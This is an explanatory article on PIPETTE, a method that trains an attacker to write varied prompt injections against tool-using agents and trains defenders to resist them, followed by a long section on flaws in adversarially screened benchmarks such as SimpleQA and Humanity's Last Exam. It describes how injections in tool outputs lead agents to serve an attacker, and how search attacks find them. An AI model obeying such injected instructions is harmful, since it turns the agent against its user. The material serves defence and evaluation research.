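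These scores support the mode-collapse explanation, but they measure mode collapse imperfectly. Nobody has checked the rating model against human judgements, and PIPETTE-Red trained on ratings from the same model. PISmith's falling score is also odd, since an attacker can't lose strategies it has already found. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out rare ones when the program chooses its 32 entries. If so, an attacker could score low partly because it often repeated itself, even if it had also found some of the missing strategies.

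### Training the agent to finish its task

Standard adversarial training made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning on the older attackers' data cut the share of these tasks that Llama completed from 40.21% to about 16%. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its reward gives zero both to an agent that obeys the attacker and to one that ignores the injection and then stops. The reward also doesn't show which part of a long run went wrong.

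PIPETTE-Blue, the defending half of PIPETTE, adds to that reward by training the model to make two checks before it acts. The model checks whether the latest tool output contains any instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It first learns to do this from its own demonstrations, and a judge model then rewards it for making the checks during reinforcement learning.

The other addition scores individual tokens. During training, the developers know exactly which text is the injection. They therefore take each token the agent wrote and calculate how likely the same model would be to write it under two different instructions:

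token score = log( probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to follow it )

A token with a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second scores log 3, or about 1.1, and reversing the probabilities gives −1.1. Training subtracts the average score, limits extreme values and adds a small share of the result to the reward for the whole run. This encourages the particular words that continued the user's task and discourages those that served the attacker, without giving the deployed agent either instruction.

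He and colleagues added these parts one at a time to Qwen3-4B, always training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks. The middle columns show results for the fixed-text attack on 420 task pairs, and the last column shows results on the 97 ordinary tasks.

| Training | Obeyed the attacker | Finished the user's task under attack | Finished ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
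| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The outcome reward alone accounts for about half of the improvement in finishing tasks under attack, and the checks account for most of the rest. The token scores mainly affected ordinary tasks, raising the number completed from 59 to 63 of 97. The original model completed 60, and a gain of three is too small to show that training made the agent more capable, but the usual loss of ability did not occur. Llama went from 39 ordinary tasks to 40.

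### Attackers that keep trying

The complete system reduced the average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and 0.43% on Llama. The search attacks TAP and GENETIC are a harder test, and He and colleagues ran them on three models, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, using the same 40 task pairs as before. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after PIPETTE's training.

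| Model | Search | Obeyed the attacker | Finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAP | 7.5 → 0.0 | 12.5 → 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GENETIC | 17.5 → 2.5 | 32.5 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 40.0 → 2.5 | 97.5 → 87.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GENETIC | 70.0 → 5.0 | 97.5 → 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TAP | 50.0 → 5.0 | 87.5 → 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GENETIC | 92.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 82.5 |

After training, attacks succeed on zero to four of the 40 task pairs (0% to 10%). Success is measured per pair after up to 250 tries, which is a stricter test than the success rate per attempt.

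The clearest drop in task completion after PIPETTE's training was on Qwen3.6-27B, which finished the user's task on 39 of the 40 pairs before training and on 35 or 36 afterwards. With SecOPD, a rival defence for the same model, these figures were 38 and 37. But this measure includes runs in which the agent finished the user's task and also obeyed the attacker. Under GENETIC, the original model obeyed the attacker on 28 pairs, so it can have finished safely on at most 12. SecOPD's model obeyed on 12, so it can have finished safely on at most 28. PIPETTE's model finished on 36 and obeyed on two, so it finished safely on at least 34, a large improvement over the original model.

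A more capable attacker might do better. The model that wrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and although it could see the agent's actions, its instructions didn't explain how PIPETTE works. An attacker who knew about the two checks could target them directly. PIPETTE also attacks only the original model and trains the defender once, so it can't find weaknesses that the training creates. He and colleagues leave further rounds of attack and training to future work, and note that an attacker might succeed too rarely against the hardened model to learn.

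### Variety, size or sampling

The results for the complete system reflect both better attacks and better training. To judge the attacks alone, He and colleagues also used the two ordinary methods from the first experiment to train models on PIPETTE-Red's collection. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with some counts calculated from the paper's percentages and training settings.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
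|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Training pairs broken, of 560 | 187 | 385 | 395 |
| Attempts made | 32,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 |
| Task pairs drawn, counting repeats | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Obeyed after reinforcement learning, of 40 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Obeyed after fine-tuning, of 40 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary tasks finished after reinforcement learning, of 97 | 53 | 59 | 58 |

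Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also produced the most robust Llama models. After reinforcement learning, Llama obeyed the attacker on 4 pairs, compared with 10 and 11 when trained on the older collections. After fine-tuning, it obeyed on 2 pairs, compared with 6 and 8.

The comparison between PISmith and PIPETTE-Red on Qwen3-4B is the most informative. The two collections are similar in size and cover almost the same number of training tasks. After reinforcement learning, the two models were about equally good at ordinary tasks, yet one obeyed the attacker on 19 pairs and the other on 8. A 16% difference in collection size is unlikely to explain this gap, especially since PISmith's collection was much larger than RL-Hammer's and the model trained on it did worse.

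The size of a collection may hardly have mattered for reinforcement learning. PIPETTE's published settings allow for 200 steps of 12 tasks each, and a quarter of the tasks have no attack, so a run draws about 1,800 attacks. If the runs on the older collections followed the same schedule, none could have used all the Qwen3-4B attacks in its collection, and the mix of attacks would have mattered more than the total.

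Sampling is harder to rule out as an explanation. PISmith made 16 attempts each time it drew a task pair, while PIPETTE-Red made six and drew three times as many pairs. PIPETTE-Red therefore returned to each task more often, at different stages of its training, which could have made its attacks more varied even without the coverage reward. On Llama, it also broke 230 of the training pairs, while PISmith broke 153, so the defender may have benefited from attacks on more kinds of task.

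He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling, and say they have not shown that low coverage is the only cause of the gap. Their explanation is still plausible, because in the 20-round inference study, the collection with the fewest near-repeats did best among human-written collections of about equal size, though it also differed from the others in ways besides variety.

The ablation experiments changed only the defender's training. A direct test would run PIPETTE-Red again with the weight on the coverage reward set to zero and everything else unchanged, then train defenders on equal numbers of attacks from each version, matched by task. It would also need several training runs and many more than 40 test pairs, because with only 40, a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

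## Benchmarks built from questions that models fail

He et al. tested PIPETTE on 40 task pairs picked because simple attacks already worked on one model. Developers build benchmarks in a similar way, by trying questions on current models and keeping the ones the models get wrong. This makes the test hard, at least for a while, but it also favours questions whose answer key is wrong, and it can make the test harder for some models than for others of equal ability.

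Developers regularly need new hard tests because models soon answer nearly every question on the old ones correctly. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its main index for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

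### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall facts without looking them up. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how they built it:

1. A paid annotator wrote a question with one answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page supporting it.
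2. The annotator read answers from four OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong.
3. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first annotator's answer.
4. The team removed the question if the two answers differed or if the supporting sources all came from one website.

This left 4,326 questions. The second step is a mild filter, because a model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 59% chance of making at least one error in four independent attempts. The test can therefore contain many questions that GPT-4 usually got right.

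When SimpleQA was released in late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7% of its questions correctly, GPT-4o 38.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions, while GPT-4o attempted nearly all of them. SimpleQA therefore also has an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

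Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score on SimpleQA as of September 2025, at 55.1, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). Scores for 2026 models are hard to find, and SimpleQA is not on Artificial Analysis's current list of tests. Haas and colleagues report that models score nearly perfectly on their corrected version when they can use tools such as web search, so the test is informative only about recall.

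### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI wanted questions at the limit of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting test, which has 2,500 public questions and a private set. Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted.

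Contributors first had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two other OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with a free-text answer qualified only if every model tested got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified.

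Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave feedback, and organisers or trained reviewers approved the final selection, but reviewers did not have to check the full solution if that would take more than five minutes. SimpleQA's second annotator could usually look up a date or a name, but few people could independently solve a research-level problem outside their own speciality.

In early 2025, scores on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the text questions. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. In tests published in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on the text questions, 40.4%. An undated 2026 ranking on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page has Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. The company's *Intelligence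 Benchmarking* page now lists the exam among its "legacy evaluations", and its main index uses a version called HLE-Diamond.

### How selection concentrates wrong labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and 20 of them have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model gives the true answer 90% of the time, so it gets 98 of the 980 correctly labelled questions wrong. It also gives the true answer to 18 of the 20 mislabelled questions, and the grading program counts those as failures. The model appears to fail 116 questions, of which 18, or about 16%, are mislabelled, compared with 2% of the full set.

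A better model makes the problem worse. If it gives the true answer 99% of the time, it fails about 10 of the correctly labelled questions and appears to fail about 20 of the mislabelled ones. About two-thirds of its apparent failures are then mislabelled. In general, if e is the share of wrong labels and a is the share of questions to which the model gives the true answer:

mislabelled share of failures = ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

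For a model that guesses, a is 0.5 and the share equals e, so selection does no harm. The share rises as the model improves.

Wrong labels also limit the score that any later model can reach. A model that always gave the true answer would score 84% (98 out of 116) on a benchmark made from the first model's failures, but only 33% on one made from the second model's failures.

When answers are free text, a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly every mislabelled question passes the screening. About 19% of the attempts at writing questions for Humanity's Last Exam passed. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of them passed, they would make up about 16% of the questions that passed. This calculation is only illustrative, because contributors probably tried some questions several times and reviewers later rejected many.

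In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered two older inference datasets in which five people had labelled each test example. The stronger the screening model, the less those people agreed about the remaining examples, which fits the calculation. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

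### Audits and corrected versions

Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, but 15 of those were grading errors and another 13 were the annotator's mistakes. The remaining 28 came from real problems with the benchmark, so the team estimated its error rate at about 3%. One question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian exhibition, but it had been shown there in two different years.

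Haas and colleagues at Google found more problems when they produced a corrected version. At one stage they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the wording was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 3%, because by then they had repeatedly favoured questions that newer models got wrong, which would have raised the share of bad questions.

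They also found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and suspect that the same annotators wrote many of its near-duplicates. An annotator who finds a type of question that models fail has little reason to look for another, just as an attacking model may settle on one strategy.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score changed as the team revised the test, although the model stayed the same. Its score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 after they removed bad questions and allowed a margin of error on numerical answers, then fell to 55.6 after they discarded 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly.

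FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% when a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on a sample of 200 questions.

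Disagreement among reviewers does not prove that an answer is wrong. Phan and colleagues describe cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others did not. They also included questions based on contributors' own unpublished experiments. A model's failure on such a question is weak evidence of anything if nobody else can confirm the answer, even though the answer may well be right.

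In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores. The table gives accuracy in percent on the text questions. The last two columns cover only the text questions where the team changed the question itself or its answer.

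| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

For most of the models tested, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. This implies that Zhai and colleagues changed about a quarter of the text questions or their answers, a share similar to those in the other audits.

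The errors affected some models more than others, and correcting them cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. The errors also made GPT-5.2 look more overconfident than it was. Phan and colleagues had treated confident wrong answers as a sign of hallucination, but some of the answers marked wrong were right. On the changed questions, correcting the key reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) from 63 to 28.

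The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to help decide which questions needed attention, so they were more likely to catch errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them. Experts made the final decisions, though.

### Fewer mistakes or different ones

Sam Bowman's objection to adversarial benchmarks would apply even if every label were correct. He made it more fully a year before his workshop talk, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021). The paper argues that collecting questions that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, because the result reflects the weaknesses of the model used to screen the questions instead of the task.

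Suppose models A and B each fail 10 of 100 questions, with no overlap, and a developer builds a benchmark from A's 10 failures. A scores 0% and B scores 100%, though they are equally accurate on the full 100. Model C fails only 5 of the 100 questions, all of them among A's failures. It is more accurate than A and B, but it scores 50% on the benchmark, well below B.

When model A is used to screen questions, the test leaves out those that A answers correctly, including ones that a later model, B, would get wrong. A researcher could therefore top the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes from A's, even if it makes just as many. Bowman and Dahl suggest that someone could do this deliberately by training a model on data that A never saw. Screening also removes questions that test skills A already has. If A handles negation well, the test will contain little negation, and a later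 model that handles it badly will lose few points.

Bowman and Dahl prefer an ordinary test that covers the full range of the task, with reliable labels and enough questions to detect small differences. They acknowledge that such a test is expensive. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

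### Unfairness to the screening model

Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of screening model matters. They used an algorithm that trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that the classifiers usually get right, and repeats. They ran it with each of 18 models on four datasets, then tested all the models on the remaining examples.

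Stronger screening models produced harder tests. Most of the models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, but after the strongest screening model filtered it, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Models that shared a pretrained base with the screening model also tended to fall several places in the ranking, and none of them rose. Bowman later described this bias against related models in his workshop talk.

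The rankings of unrelated models also changed depending on which model was used to screen the questions. Some of this may be noise, because scores on the hardest tests were so close that a few questions could change the rankings.

Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in human-written data. RoBERTa, the target in ANLI's last two rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. They drew no strong conclusion, because only two of the models they tested had been targets in such datasets.

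It is hard to tell how much screening questions against a model lowers its score relative to other models on the newer benchmarks. Four of the models that screened questions for Humanity's Last Exam scored between 2.7% and 8.0% at release, and four that did not scored between 3.0% and 13.4%. The second group included newer reasoning models, which might have done better anyway. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues took Claude's low score as a sign that the questions were also hard for models other than GPT-4. GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the selection may have narrowed its lead.

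### What such tests are still good for

Phang and colleagues still think adversarial benchmarks can be viable if researchers test a wide range of models and do not judge a benchmark's difficulty by the score of the model used to select its questions. A wrong answer to a properly checked question is a real failure, regardless of how the question was found. Developers can also repeat the selection when a benchmark becomes too easy. According to Potts's slides, the best models at first scored below 48% on HellaSwag, which replaced SWAG, while people scored above 95%. Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version of their exam, HLE-Rolling.

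The questions can also be about things many users want to know. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) builds one of its tests by starting with such questions and keeping those that are hard for models.

Bowman and Dahl's argument implies that a low score does not measure the model's error rate on the task and that close rankings are unreliable, especially when one model is related to the screening model. The reply supports using these tests to find weaknesses and check whether a later model has fixed them, but not to call the later model better overall, because selection leaves out so much of the task. Kaushik and colleagues found the same gap in training data, where successful attacks contained fewer of the questions people ordinarily ask. A developer could fill this gap by keeping a random sample of the unselected questions and reporting scores on both sets.

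Updating a test also makes its new scores not directly comparable with earlier ones. A model that scores 55% on the old version and 30% on the new one has not become worse, so a developer who wants to measure a trend has to run old and new models on the same questions.

### Rising scores and robustness

A small part of any rise from near zero is due to chance, because a model's answers vary between attempts and even the models used to screen the questions get some right when they try again. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small changes near zero. This variation is far too small to explain the rise from 13.4% to 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models evidently know more or reason better, though some may also have seen the public questions in training. The private set can help detect that, and Artificial Analysis now gives private questions more weight in its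 index.

But the exam does not measure robustness, because it presents each question in only one wording, with no irrelevant details, user objections, or planted instructions. Measuring robustness to attack requires separate tests, such as OpenAI's held-out attacks on GPT-5.6.

Even harmless variations of a prompt can expose failures that a single score doesn't show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8% of the groups. Most of the remaining errors involved pictures.

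Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 96% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 85% of the time. The result therefore shows that a model with a nearly perfect score can still have a substantial chance of making an error somewhere in a series of easy tasks, but it doesn't show that rewording a prompt causes many extra failures.

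### Tests generated for each model

A fixed test can include only weaknesses that were known when it was written. In the July 2025 talk *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong proposed "task elicitation", which generates new test data in response to the model under test to look for weaknesses that existing benchmarks may miss. Wong also introduced a benchmark for covert attacks spread over several steps, which tests of single exchanges are very unlikely to detect.

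Generating questions separately for each model avoids the bias towards one screening model, since each search targets that model's own weaknesses. But scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. Occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system might solve this problem. Bowman and Dahl support such competitions, although they oppose adversarial selection for fixed benchmarks. With equal budgets for each search, a developer could report how many attempts it took to find each failure.

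The answers would still need checking, because as models improve, true failures become rarer and errors in the generated answer key will make up a growing share of apparent failures. Programs that build a problem from its solution, like the one Yang and colleagues used for mathematics, largely avoid such errors, but few subjects allow this approach. Wong sees a different obstacle for safety tests. As models become more capable, the test material has to involve higher stakes, which could shut out most academic researchers.
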